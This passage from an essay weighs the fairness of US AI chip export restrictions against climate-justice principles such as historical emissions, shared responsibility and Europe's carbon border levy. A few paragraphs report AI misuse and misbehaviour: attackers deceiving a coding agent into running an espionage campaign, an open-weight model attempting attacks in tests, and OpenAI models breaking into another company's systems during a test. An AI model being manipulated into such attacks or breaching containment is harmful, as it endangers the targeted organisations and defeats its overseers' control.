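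Governments control explosives and missile parts for this reason, and few people think a state wrongs its neighbours by declining to arm them. The state may even have a duty to refuse. Barry holds that a country contributes to harm when it sells weapons to a regime that terrorises its people, and that knowingly providing the means is an especially bad way to contribute. If American chips trained a model that helped someone release a deadly virus, the US government could not say that it had merely failed to prevent the release, because it would have licensed the sale. Officials may therefore have to choose between enabling an economic loss abroad and enabling mass death, in which case they should accept the economic loss.

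This argument also gives the US government a better answer about third countries. If a Taiwanese factory makes its chips with American tools, the United States has contributed to whatever those chips do, so it has its own reason to care who buys them.

Withholding chips might be justified even if not every buyer is dangerous. Officials cannot always distinguish a university from a front company, and an honest buyer may resell its chips or lose control of them. If one cluster in a thousand would lead to a catastrophe and nobody could tell which, refusing to sell any of them might be the lesser evil, even though 999 innocent buyers would go without.

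But the argument justifies only as much restriction as the danger requires. If a meter on Bruno's pump would protect the aquifer, the mayor should require a meter. If inspections or monitored cloud access would make a Brazilian cluster safe enough, a refusal is unnecessary and, on Fabre's account, unjustified. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was sensible for this reason. Its much larger allowances for American companies are harder to explain by danger alone, though the US government can arguably supervise those companies more closely.

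Selling H200 chips to China could seem hypocritical if the seller withholds them from other countries. According to Hecht, Fabre argues that states with double standards do not always lose their standing to impose sanctions. This seems right, since a seller's inconsistency does not make a dangerous chip safe. Still, officials who judge that China can have a chip will struggle to show that they must withhold it from a university in São Paulo.

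The argument cannot justify protecting a commercial lead. Ana is allowed to take Carla's customers by making a better pump, because nobody has a right to be free of competition. But if the mayor stops Carla from selling to Bruno to keep his own town's farms ahead, he causes a loss that he cannot justify by pointing to the aquifer, and it is inaccurate for him to say "we only withheld a benefit."

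Most government restrictions are therefore better described as enabling losses, or preventing other people from supplying a benefit, than as merely failing to benefit excluded countries. A serious danger can justify such restrictions, which need less justification than an attack but more than Ana's refusal to sell.

### What an excluded country is owed if there is no harm

Even if the no-harm argument succeeds, withholding chips or models may still be wrong. Foot points out that we may be failing in charity, sometimes grossly, if we do not help people, even when they have no right to our goods or services. Barry and Øverland hold that we must make moderate sacrifices to help people in severe need through no fault of their own. If we repeatedly fail to do so, the sacrifices required of us later can rise substantially.

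For AI, this duty would depend on how badly people need the technology and how cheaply and safely someone can provide it. Giving a poor country's hospitals remote access to a diagnostic model, or helping its security agency find flaws in the software that runs its water supply, would cost an American company or the US government little and spread few dangerous capabilities. Supplying 50,000 advanced chips would cost a great deal and might be dangerous. The duty could therefore require the United States to put a country that never planned a data centre ahead of Malaysia, even though Malaysia has lost more from the restrictions.

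Some duties do not depend on severe need. A provider that has encouraged people to build their work around its model should give them notice before withdrawing it, except in an emergency. A government that trades access for concessions should not exploit a buyer's lack of alternatives, especially if it removed those alternatives itself.

The no-harm argument could also be wrong without officials being able to tell. Barry and Øverland discuss rich people who are unsure whether they have contributed to severe poverty, and argue that they should not wait for proof that would satisfy a court. Because giving the very poor too little is worse than giving them too much, the rich should err towards paying more when in doubt. This reasoning applies to a restricting state when the people who may have lost out are very poor, but it is much weaker when they are investors in Johor or Abu Dhabi.

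## Who created the risk: AI developers compared with historical carbon emitters

A Brazilian official who objects to losing access to chips can also say that Brazil did not build the AI systems that worry the US government. Developing countries made a similar complaint about climate change in the 1990s, that rich countries had put most of the extra carbon dioxide into the air and now wanted everyone to emit less. Economists and philosophers have debated this complaint ever since. Much of their work applies to AI, though some of it depends on facts about carbon dioxide that have no counterpart in AI.

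### Causing a problem, deserving blame and having to fix it

Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, follows the philosopher David Miller in distinguishing several kinds of responsibility. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something he did was one of its causes, and morally responsible if he deserves praise or blame for it. He has remedial responsibility if it is his job to put things right, whether or not he did anything wrong.

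The person who causes harm is often not the person who should pay for it. Butt discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a man who comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through a freak series of coincidences, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and burns his neighbour. The man caused the burn, but nobody could have foreseen it, and Butt sees no compelling reason to make him pay. By contrast, someone who has promised to cover another person's costs must pay for damage he had no part in.

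Miller thinks we can acquire a duty to fix a problem because we caused it, are to blame for it, benefit from it, or are able to help. He doubts that any formula can rank these reasons. For AI, the ranking matters little in extreme cases. A leading American developer helps cause the risk, profits from its models and can afford to make them safer, while almost none of this is true of the Brazilian university. The ranking matters more for a Taiwanese chip factory, which contributes to the risk and profits from it but trains no models.

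We should also separate responsibility for past acts, such as poisoning a river, from responsibility for future risk, such as the risk from explosives stored next to a school. The argument about historical emissions is mostly about who should clean up harm already done. An AI catastrophe has not happened yet, so the main question is who must reduce the risk.

### Neumayer's case for counting old emissions

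The United States emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2025, more than a fifth of the world's 2,651 billion tonnes, according to *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026). China emitted 13% and the European Union 12%. The 133 countries that emitted least, home to more than three billion people, together emitted less than the United States.

Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, argues that past emissions should affect how much each country may emit in future. He starts from an equal share for every person, regardless of where or when they live, and works out how far each country has exceeded its share. For each past year:

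emission debt = country's emissions − (country's share of world population × world emissions)

Both emissions figures include only gas that is still in the atmosphere. The country's total debt is the sum of its yearly debts. A country with a positive debt would receive fewer emission rights than its population justifies until it had made up the difference, and a country with a negative debt would receive more.

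We can apply this roughly to Evans's figures. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its equal share of 2,651 billion tonnes would be about 106 billion, and it has emitted about 436 billion tonnes more. The true debt is different because the American share of world population has changed since 1850 and some of the gas has left the air, but correcting for these would not make it small.

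Neumayer gives three reasons for counting past emissions. Warming depends on greenhouse gas accumulated over a long time, so a rule based only on this year's emissions would not reflect how the damage happens. In 1974, rich countries themselves endorsed the principle that polluters should pay. Nobody made the atmosphere, so people born later or in poorer countries should have the same opportunity to use it.

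### Ignorance, death and inherited benefits

The best-known objection to Neumayer's rule is that past emitters did not know their emissions were harmful. Svante Arrhenius published a paper on carbon dioxide and temperature in 1896, but Neumayer accepts that the public and politicians became aware of the problem only in the mid-1980s. Many philosophers think it unfair to charge people for consequences they could not have anticipated. Neumayer replies that in civil law, ignorance does not usually exempt anyone from paying for damage. He adds that he is not blaming rich countries, but arguing that they used more than their share of a common resource and owe the difference, even if they used it innocently.

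Butt concedes more to the objectors by accepting, for the sake of argument, that ignorance can excuse people from paying, but he denies that it excuses those who would have done the same thing had they known. He imagines a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances. The company learns that one makes people ill but keeps using both. The other then turns out to be just as harmful, which nobody could have known. Butt thinks the company should pay the victims of both, because its continued use of the first substance shows that it would have used the second even if it had known of the harm.

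Butt thinks the industrial powers would also have burned coal if they had known the harm it would do. They were subjugating other peoples for much of the period, so they would hardly have given up coal for the sake of those peoples' descendants, and they kept emitting after scientists warned them. This is persuasive but not conclusive. As Butt admits, a country that already depends on coal may find it hard to stop, even if it would never have started had it known the harm. Governments also acted quickly in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

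Many of the emitters are also dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes two replies to this objection, that the emitters were states which still exist, and that people alive today benefit from what their ancestors did. Neumayer relies mainly on the second reply, and cites a study of 11 world regions in which differences in past contributions to carbon dioxide explained about two thirds of the differences in income per person. Few people would deny that burning coal and oil helped make these regions rich, though the correlation does not prove it.

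Philosophers still disagree about how much past emissions matter for present duties. Gosseries (2024), in *Past emissions and distributive climate duties*, notes how hard it is to make polluters pay across generations, and he has argued elsewhere that emissions before 1990 are morally unimportant for present duties. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, replies that people may have special duties because they benefit from those emissions.

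Some benefits of industrialization spread to other countries, which can also help the rich countries' case. Modern medicine and cleaner technology came partly from industrial economies and have raised living standards elsewhere. Neumayer accepts this in principle and would allow a slight discount for it, but he guesses that the emitting countries kept the vast majority of the gains.

### Tonnes and probabilities

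A tonne of carbon dioxide from São Paulo warms the planet as much as a tonne from Chicago, and total warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, so Neumayer can divide responsibility by adding up tonnes. AI risk has no such unit. Suppose three developers train models with 70, 20 and 10 units of computing power, and only a model trained with at least 60 units could cause a catastrophe. The largest developer then creates all of the risk with 70% of the computing power. If better algorithms lower the threshold to 15 units, the second developer also creates risk, although its computing power has not changed.

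People can owe something for creating a risk even if the harm never comes, so the absence of an AI catastrophe does not show that AI developers owe nothing. If a man keeps a tiger in his garden and his neighbours have to build higher fences, it is odd for him to say that they should pay because the tiger has not bitten anyone. An excluded country's loss is like the cost of the fences, because it is real now and results at least partly from a danger that other people created.

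Some climate ethicists already think in terms of risk. Avram Hiller, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is normally wrong to do something with a higher expected harm than an easily available alternative. If a training run had a 1% chance of killing a million people, its expected harm would be 10,000 deaths, and a developer would need a very good reason to skip an extra month of safety testing that would halve the chance. This principle is hard to apply because nobody knows whether the chance is 1%, 10% or 0.001%.

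Henry Shue thinks people ought to make a disaster less likely, even without a precise estimate of its probability, if three conditions hold: the possible loss is massive, the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating, and prevention is not excessively expensive. They should continue until further effort would be too expensive. Cyberattacks that use AI arguably meet the requirement for a well-understood mechanism, since investigators have observed such attacks. It is less clear that an AI system escaping human control does, because experts disagree about how or whether it would happen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate against human extinction by AI. It acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, but treats general expert agreement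 that the probability is above zero as enough. That seems too weak by itself, because the probability of almost any disaster is above zero, but the case is stronger when many of the people building the technology consider the danger serious.

### Why ignorance excuses developers less

Carbon dioxide emissions began doing damage long before most people had heard a warning, whereas the warnings about AI have come before the damage, some of them from developers. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have expressed concern about the existential risk from AI. In a 2022 survey that they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in development, but no pause followed.

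The excuse made for historical emitters in the climate debate was that they had no reason to suspect any harm. An AI developer that has publicly described a danger cannot use that excuse. The developer could reply that warning of a risk is different from knowing about it. This is true, and the developer may still be surprised by how the danger arises, but its uncertainty about the size of the danger was a reason to find out more before going ahead.

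Butt's test is also easier to apply to AI, because developers were warned and went ahead, so nobody has to guess how they would have responded to a warning. They often argue that stopping alone would have left the field to less careful rivals, which may be true. If so, a developer that takes more care than its rivals deserves less blame, but it still helped create the risk and can owe something for it.

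Governments have little excuse for ignorance of the risk either. Britain's deputy prime minister told the United Nations in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ordinary users have a much better excuse. Wündisch (2017) argues in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990* that individuals, unlike governments, may still be excusably ignorant about their emissions, even if highly educated and with almost unlimited access to information. By the same reasoning, a student in Recife who asks a chatbot about chemistry homework is not to blame for the risk from frontier models, even though her subscription pays a tiny part of the cost of developing the next one.

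The other objections to charging historical carbon emitters have less force against AI developers. The companies that built today's frontier models still exist, so charging them would not make people pay for what their grandparents did. Many philosophers also see a reason not to charge very poor people for their emissions, since they may need to burn fuel to live decently, but nobody needs to train a frontier model to meet basic needs.

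The benefits of AI spread faster than those of Victorian coal. People in Nairobi can use an American model on the day it is released, so the developer can fairly say that they share in the gains. But a government that cuts off their access cannot use this argument against them, because the restriction takes away the benefit that was supposed to make the risk acceptable.

### Others who contribute

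Developers do not create the risk alone, because they could not build frontier models without chips and investment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

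The United States hosts most of the leading AI developers, and its government has promoted American AI abroad. The government therefore restricts other countries partly because of a risk it helped create. This does not make the restrictions wrong, since those who contribute to a risk should help reduce it. But it weakens any claim that the government is a neutral guardian entitled to pass the costs on to other countries.

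Users can turn a model into a weapon. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations by presenting the work to it as a test of defences. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The spies deserve most of the blame for that campaign because they lied to get Anthropic's tool to help them, although a developer that knows attackers often lie should check more carefully.

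A company that publishes a model's weights may help many honest people, including defenders in excluded countries, but it can no longer cut off a user who misuses the model. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its developer, Moonshot, therefore bears some responsibility for what users do with it, and more than a company that can monitor its users and close their accounts. How much more depends partly on how far the model exceeds what was already freely available.

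Sometimes responsibility for a risk depends only on the developer's own conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news stories that said the models had gone rogue, because such stories shift responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

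Most people outside the United States and China are at the far end of this chain. They use the models but, as Vashistha (2026) points out in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, they have little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Some firms abroad have a weaker complaint because they are partly at fault, for example for helping barred buyers obtain chips.

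### What national shares can and cannot show

Estimates of which countries have the chips are AI's closest equivalent to a table of national emissions. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Researchers are concentrated in the same two countries. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) cites a study of more than 10,000 people who published at a leading AI conference in 2025, three-quarters of whom worked for American or Chinese employers.

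An older Epoch AI estimate gives the performance of AI computer clusters by location in May 2025. The table compares both estimates with Evans's figures for carbon dioxide.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 1850–2025 | 20% | 13% | 67% |

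AI computing power is much more concentrated than historical emissions, but it is a weak measure of risk. If risk were measured by computing power, the United States would be responsible for nearly three-quarters of the total and the 150 middle-tier countries for very little.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the companies developing the most advanced models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A data centre that recommends videos counts as much towards the world total as an equally powerful one that trains a frontier model, although it adds far less to the risk of catastrophe.

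The result also depends on whether we count chips by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Including those chips could change the figure considerably. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the ones they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If an American company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, counting by location would assign responsibility for the model to Malaysia.

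Computing power does not closely track what models can do. By the measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7% as of March 2026, although the United States had received about seven times as much computing power. Counting models gives another ratio. The Next Web reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their 2024 total. But such a count gives dangerous and harmless models the same weight. It also ignores safeguards, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened because of poor containment, not because OpenAI had more chips than anyone else.

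The figures are more useful for ruling countries out than for comparing the largest contributors. Bolivia, for example, is very unlikely to have created a noticeable share of the risk, because it has hardly any advanced chips and so could not have trained a frontier model at home. But we can't use the figures to determine whether the United States has created twice or ten times as much risk as China.

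### Three developers and 6.97%

Invented numbers can show how responsibility might be divided if we did know the risks. Suppose that there are only three developers, and that over the next ten years Alder has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, Birch a 3% chance and Cedar, a small company in an excluded country, a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that whatever happens at one company makes no difference to the chances at the others. The world avoids a catastrophe only if all three companies do, so the total risk is:

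1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.999 ≈ 6.97%

If a restriction stops Cedar, the total falls to 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 = 6.88%, a reduction of about 0.09 percentage points. If regulation instead halves Alder's risk to 2%, the total falls to about 5.03%, a reduction of 1.94 points. Halving the largest contributor's risk therefore lowers the total about 21 times as much as removing the smallest contributor.

Stopping Cedar may still be reasonable, since it might cost very little and a government could act on Alder too. But a government that stops Cedar and leaves Alder alone barely reduces the risk, and it puts the cost on the company that contributed least to it.

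The obvious methods of dividing the 6.97 points of risk among the three companies give shares that don't add up to that total. Removing one company and keeping the other two reduces the risk by 3.88 points for Alder, 2.88 for Birch and 0.093 for Cedar, which add up to 6.85. The risks each company would create alone are 4, 3 and 0.1 points, which add up to 7.1.

The totals differ because the risks overlap. There is a 0.12% chance (4% of 3%) that both Alder and Birch would cause a catastrophe. In that case, removing only Alder would not prevent a catastrophe, because Birch would still cause one. The shares therefore depend on the order of removal. Alder's share is 3.88 points if we remove it first and 4 points if we remove it last, after Birch and Cedar.

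The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the companies could leave. Three companies can leave in six orders. Alder leaves first in two of them (3.876 points each time), last in two (4 points each time), second after Cedar in one (3.88 points), and second after Birch in one (3.996 points). The average is 3.94 points.

| Developer | Removed first (points) | Removed last (points) | Shapley value (points) | Share of total |
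|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 56.5% |
| Birch | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 42.1% |
| Cedar | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 1.4% |
| Total | 6.85 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 100% |

Climate scientists have the same problem with methane, because each extra tonne traps less heat as the gas builds up. Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, divided past warming among 14 groups of countries, with shipping and aviation as a separate group. When he removed one group at a time, the contributions added up to only 0.739°C of the 0.762°C total. The missing 0.023°C is equivalent to about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. When he used Shapley values instead, no warming was left unallocated.

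The choice of method hardly matters in the three-developer example, because the overlaps are tiny, but it matters a great deal when a catastrophe needs two contributors. Suppose there is a 2% chance of disaster if one company builds a powerful model and another publishes its weights, and no chance if either refuses. Each company appears responsible for the whole 2%, because removing either one eliminates it, yet each can also claim responsibility for none of it, because neither would create any risk alone. The Shapley value assigns one percentage point to each company.

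Splitting the causal contribution equally may still divide the blame unfairly. The publisher may have known about the danger while the developer did not, or the developer may have begged the publisher not to publish. Wheatley similarly says that his method concerns only the causes of warming, and that deciding who is responsible takes a further moral judgement. For AI, we would also need the probabilities, which nobody can estimate to the nearest percentage point.

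### The compute haven

The restricting state can reasonably reply that Cedar's risk may not be 0.1%. A newcomer could have weaker security, less experienced staff and no regulator. Belfield worries that a country might deliberately become a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and attract developers who want to avoid safety rules elsewhere. He asks why states with strict rules would export advanced chips to a country that undercuts both their safety and their companies.

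If Cedar's risk is 2%, the total rises to 8.74%. Stopping Cedar would then lower the total by 1.86 percentage points, and halving Alder's risk would lower it by 1.90. Stopping a sufficiently careless company with a small fraction of Alder's chips could therefore reduce the total risk about as much as a major reform at Alder.

Cedar could also make other companies more dangerous. Suppose Cedar's own risk is only 0.1%, but Alder cuts its safety tests short for fear of losing customers, which raises Alder's risk from 4% to 4.5%. The total risk is then about 7.46%, and keeping Cedar out would lower it by 0.58 points, about six times as much as before. But Alder is mostly to blame for the extra risk, because it chose to cut its tests. It would be strange to make Cedar bear the burden of Alder's carelessness just because stopping Cedar is one way to prevent it.

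Climate history partly supports the restricting state's case. According to Carbon Brief's *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, China's cumulative emissions were 41% of the EU's in 1992 but had passed the EU's by the end of 2023. A climate policy that ignored China because of its small past contribution would have missed much of the later growth in emissions. Similarly, a country that has created no AI risk so far may create some if it obtains enough chips, and a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe must consider that possibility.

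The excluded country can answer that a prediction about its future conduct does not make it responsible for the present risk. We may keep an unlicensed person off the road, but we do not make them pay for other people's accidents. The restricting state also needs evidence that this particular country would be careless. Inexperience is not enough, particularly since OpenAI, one of the world's most experienced developers, failed to contain its own models in a test.

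A compute haven would also need a developer. Belfield expects frontier training runs to become so expensive that almost no company could afford them, so the most likely developer is a large American or Chinese company that wants to escape its own government's rules. The risk would then come mainly from a company in one of the two leading countries. The US government could deal with American companies directly by applying its safety rules to them wherever they train their models. That would not work for a Chinese company, or for a local one if better algorithms made dangerous models cheap to train. Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken his case for controlling chips, because a haven might then need far fewer of them.

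Under the international agency Belfield proposes, no country would lose access to chips simply for being a newcomer, and a country that failed to meet the safety standards could try again. He accepts that critics may still find it unfair that some countries are allowed a dangerous technology and others are not. But a country that meets the standards is no longer a compute haven, so a government would need another reason to refuse to sell it chips.

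## Sharing the burden by contribution, ability to pay and benefit received

Governments have argued since the early 1990s about how to divide the cost of climate change, which some countries did far more than others to cause. They settled on a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities. Every state must help, but those that contributed more to the problem, or can afford more, should do more and start earlier. Although the principle wasn't written with AI in mind, it is the most developed attempt to share such a cost, and a country that objects to a unilateral AI restriction can draw on much of it.

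### What governments agreed on the climate

Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) expects more of developed countries because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and because of the technology and money they have. It does not rank these two grounds, though one can apply to a country more than the other. For example, a country that grew rich on banking may have plenty of money but few emissions.

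The United States accepted only the second, agreeing in a written statement at the summit that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their wealth and expertise. It denied that Principle 7 created any obligation or liability for it, or reduced developing countries' responsibilities. Governments still disagree about whether rich countries should pay because they can or because they owe it.

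Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) made the principle part of a treaty. Developed countries should take the lead, and all parties should consider the needs of developing countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". Under Article 4, developing countries must also adopt climate programmes, but rich countries pay the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a coal plant costs $100 million and a wind farm with the same output costs $120 million, rich countries pay $20 million. Article 4 also states that how much developing countries do will depend on whether the money and technology arrive.

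In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments moved away from dividing countries into two fixed groups. Every country now sets its own target, and the principle applies "in the light of different national circumstances", though developed countries should still take the lead.

The International Court of Justice interpreted this principle in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Such opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts take them seriously. The Court held that the principle reflects a need to share burdens equitably, taking into account states' past and current emissions and their present capabilities. It read the words added in the Paris Agreement as recognising that a country's status as "developing" is not permanent. Every country must prepare a climate plan, but the standard for judging the plan varies with the country's past emissions and level of development.

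Two of the Court's findings limit what an excluded country could do with the principle. First, the principle creates no new obligations and only helps to interpret treaties and customary rules about the environment. No treaty gives countries a right to chips or models, so there is none for the principle to help interpret. Second, the Court declined to treat "polluter pays" as part of the law that applied, because none of the climate treaties contains it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. Past emissions therefore affect how much a state must do, but they do not by themselves entitle another state to demand payment from it, and Brazil likewise could not demand payment from the United States for AI risk.

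### Climate burdens start at the top

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 formally placed the first obligations on the largest past contributors to emissions. It set binding limits for 37 developed and former communist countries and the European Union, averaging 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and set none for developing countries.

A unilateral AI restriction can reverse this order. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the chips that Indian or Polish companies could buy without special approval, while American companies could have installed as many as they liked at home. It would therefore have restricted many countries with very little computing power but not the country with the most. The climate equivalent would be an American ban on selling turbines to countries that had burned hardly any coal, with no limit on American power stations.

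American companies also bear a burden, as US officials could point out, because they lose sales. But the climate principle places a different burden on large contributors. The Kyoto Protocol called for them to limit the activity that caused the danger.

A better argument against exempting low contributors from safety limits is that an exempt country could become a compute haven, where developers go to avoid the limits. One careless laboratory there could cause an AI catastrophe even if the country has contributed nothing to the risk so far, so exempting it might be reckless.

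This seems right, but it only settles who must obey the limits, and other countries could pay for compliance. Under the climate convention, developing countries are expected to act and rich countries to cover the extra cost. An AI agreement could similarly hold a cluster in São Paulo to the same security standards as one in Texas and have richer states pay for the guards, inspections and monitoring. It should probably not copy the convention's clause making developing countries' efforts depend on that money, because a late payment could leave a cluster with dangerous models uninspected for a year, which is worse than a wind farm opening a year late.

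### When climate policy itself does the damage

The convention also covers the harm that one country's climate policy does to another's economy, which is much closer to the cost of a chip restriction. Negotiators call such policies response measures. For example, if Europeans switch to electric cars, Nigeria sells less oil. Under Article 4.8, governments must give full consideration to what developing countries need because of climate change or response measures. Possible remedies include funding, insurance and technology. Article 4.10 specifically covers economies that depend heavily on fossil fuels. In the Paris Agreement, governments again promised to take such concerns into account.

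The Court concluded that the wording of Article 4.8 gives states some discretion but still binds them. A government that never considered how its policy affected other countries would presumably break the rule, but it would be much harder to show a breach by a government that studied those effects carefully and then did nothing.

Oil exporters made the most use of these clauses. According to *Climate Negotiations on Response Measures*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, large exporters drove the issue for the first two decades because they wanted compensation for the sales they expected to lose. Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, reports that Saudi Arabia regularly proposed this and that most people saw the idea as an insult to vulnerable countries such as small island states, which climate change itself threatens far more.

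The clauses have led to meetings and studies, but not to a fund that pays for losses. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 April 2015* (2015) found that governments had made little progress on response measures since their 2011 conference in Durban. A committee of experts now studies the subject. Its annual report (UNFCCC, 2025) states that it met twice in 2025 and worked on a plan for 2026 to 2030. C2ES's *Climate and Trade Dialogue* (2026) notes that the committee's work plan first mentioned "cross-border impacts" in 2024, thirty-two years after governments adopted the convention. The convention secretariat's page *Impact of implementation of response measures* credits the Paris Agreement with having further "institutionalized the discussion".

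Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments ended the annual climate conference in November 2026 without consensus on the forum that discusses response measures. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, and blame the European Union for the collapse of the main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) confirms that the text failed and notes that it lacked clear references to a disputed subject, which Chatterjee and Kung identify as the move away from fossil fuels.

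The weak wording is only part of the explanation. The oil exporters, who were the leading claimants, were also unsympathetic because they wanted payment for lost sales of the product that caused the problem. Some losers from AI restrictions are in a similar position. A data-centre owner in Johor who rented chips to barred Chinese companies has lost income from the trade that the US government considered dangerous, but a Brazilian university that was refused chips for medical research had no part in that trade. If one vague clause covered both, the owner might well dominate the negotiations, as the oil exporters did, because he has more money at stake and better lawyers.

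### Europe's carbon border levy

The nearest existing case to a unilateral AI restriction is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods pay for their emissions under the EU's carbon market, and the levy stops foreign producers from undercutting them by making the same goods where carbon is free. When the levy applies in full, the charge will be roughly:

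charge = (EU carbon price − carbon price paid at home) × emissions

Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of emissions, and the producer has already paid its own government €10 per tonne of emissions. The importer owes (80 − 10) × 2 = €140 for each tonne of steel. The levy entered its main phase in January 2026. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, describes this as part of a turn from abstract debate to practice. The EU is phasing the levy in until 2034, and importers only begin buying certificates in 2027, so estimates of its cost are still forecasts.

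UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published the best-known forecast of the levy's effects in *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021). With a carbon price of $44 per tonne, adding the levy would lower incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion, raise them in developed countries by $2.5 billion, and cut global emissions by only about 0.1%. A 2023 study by the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics estimated that Africa would lose about 0.9% of GDP, or $25 billion a year, in a harsh scenario. The two estimates differ so much because they assume different carbon prices and cover different goods. Much of the affected trade comes from China, India and Turkey, so the total for developing countries is a poor guide to losses among the poorest exporters.

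The EU does not exempt the least developed countries. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, which spares small businesses paperwork, as the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have done.

In 2022 the European Parliament wanted the EU to give the least developed countries at least as much as its carbon border levy (CBAM) raised, to help them produce more cleanly. The final law promises support but does not reserve the revenue for it. The European Commission instead proposed putting 75% into the EU's own budget, and expected this to bring in about €1.5 billion a year from 2028. Even the whole revenue would cover less than half of the loss that UNCTAD forecast for developing countries, so a refund would not have fully compensated all of them. But it would have made Climate Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra more credible when he argued in November 2025 that "the best CBAM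 is actually one that doesn't make any money". Down To Earth's *EU rejects claims CBAM is unilateral* reports that he also denied that the levy was a unilateral trade measure.

Many of the affected governments disagree. At a climate and trade dialogue in Bonn in June 2026, developing countries complained about compliance costs and lost market access, according to Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026* (2026). Many asked for a systematic study of the effects. The Arab Group of 22 states pointed out that it had produced less than 2% of historical emissions, against roughly 55% for the rich countries that owe climate finance. Down To Earth's *COP30 launches forum to navigate climate and trade tensions* reports that China argued at the previous year's conference that talks on border charges must start from common but differentiated responsibilities.

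Some of the treaty language supports these critics. In the Rio Declaration, governments agreed to avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside an importing country's jurisdiction. The convention is more lenient and rules out only unilateral measures that discriminate unjustifiably or disguise protectionism. At the 2025 conference, the hosts proposed several ways to pursue the matter, including a technical platform to examine cross-border impacts, according to Down To Earth's *COP30*. Climate Group's *Moving beyond arguing about CBAM* reports that governments ultimately repeated the convention's wording and agreed to hold three annual dialogues.

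The levy is still fairer than most AI restrictions in two ways. First, European steelmakers also pay for their carbon, whereas American developers face no cap on their chips at home. Second, a foreign steelmaker can lower its charge by cutting emissions, or its government can introduce a carbon price and keep the money. A university refused an export licence may have no fee it can pay and no published standard it can meet. By the standard of climate law, the levy's main fault is that a poor exporter pays the same rate as a rich one.

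### Contribution

Henry Shue made the philosophical case for unequal burdens in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). His first principle is that when a party has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least until the advantage is gone. This is a version of the contributor-pays principle. Shue sees it as a way to restore equality, which need not involve punishment.

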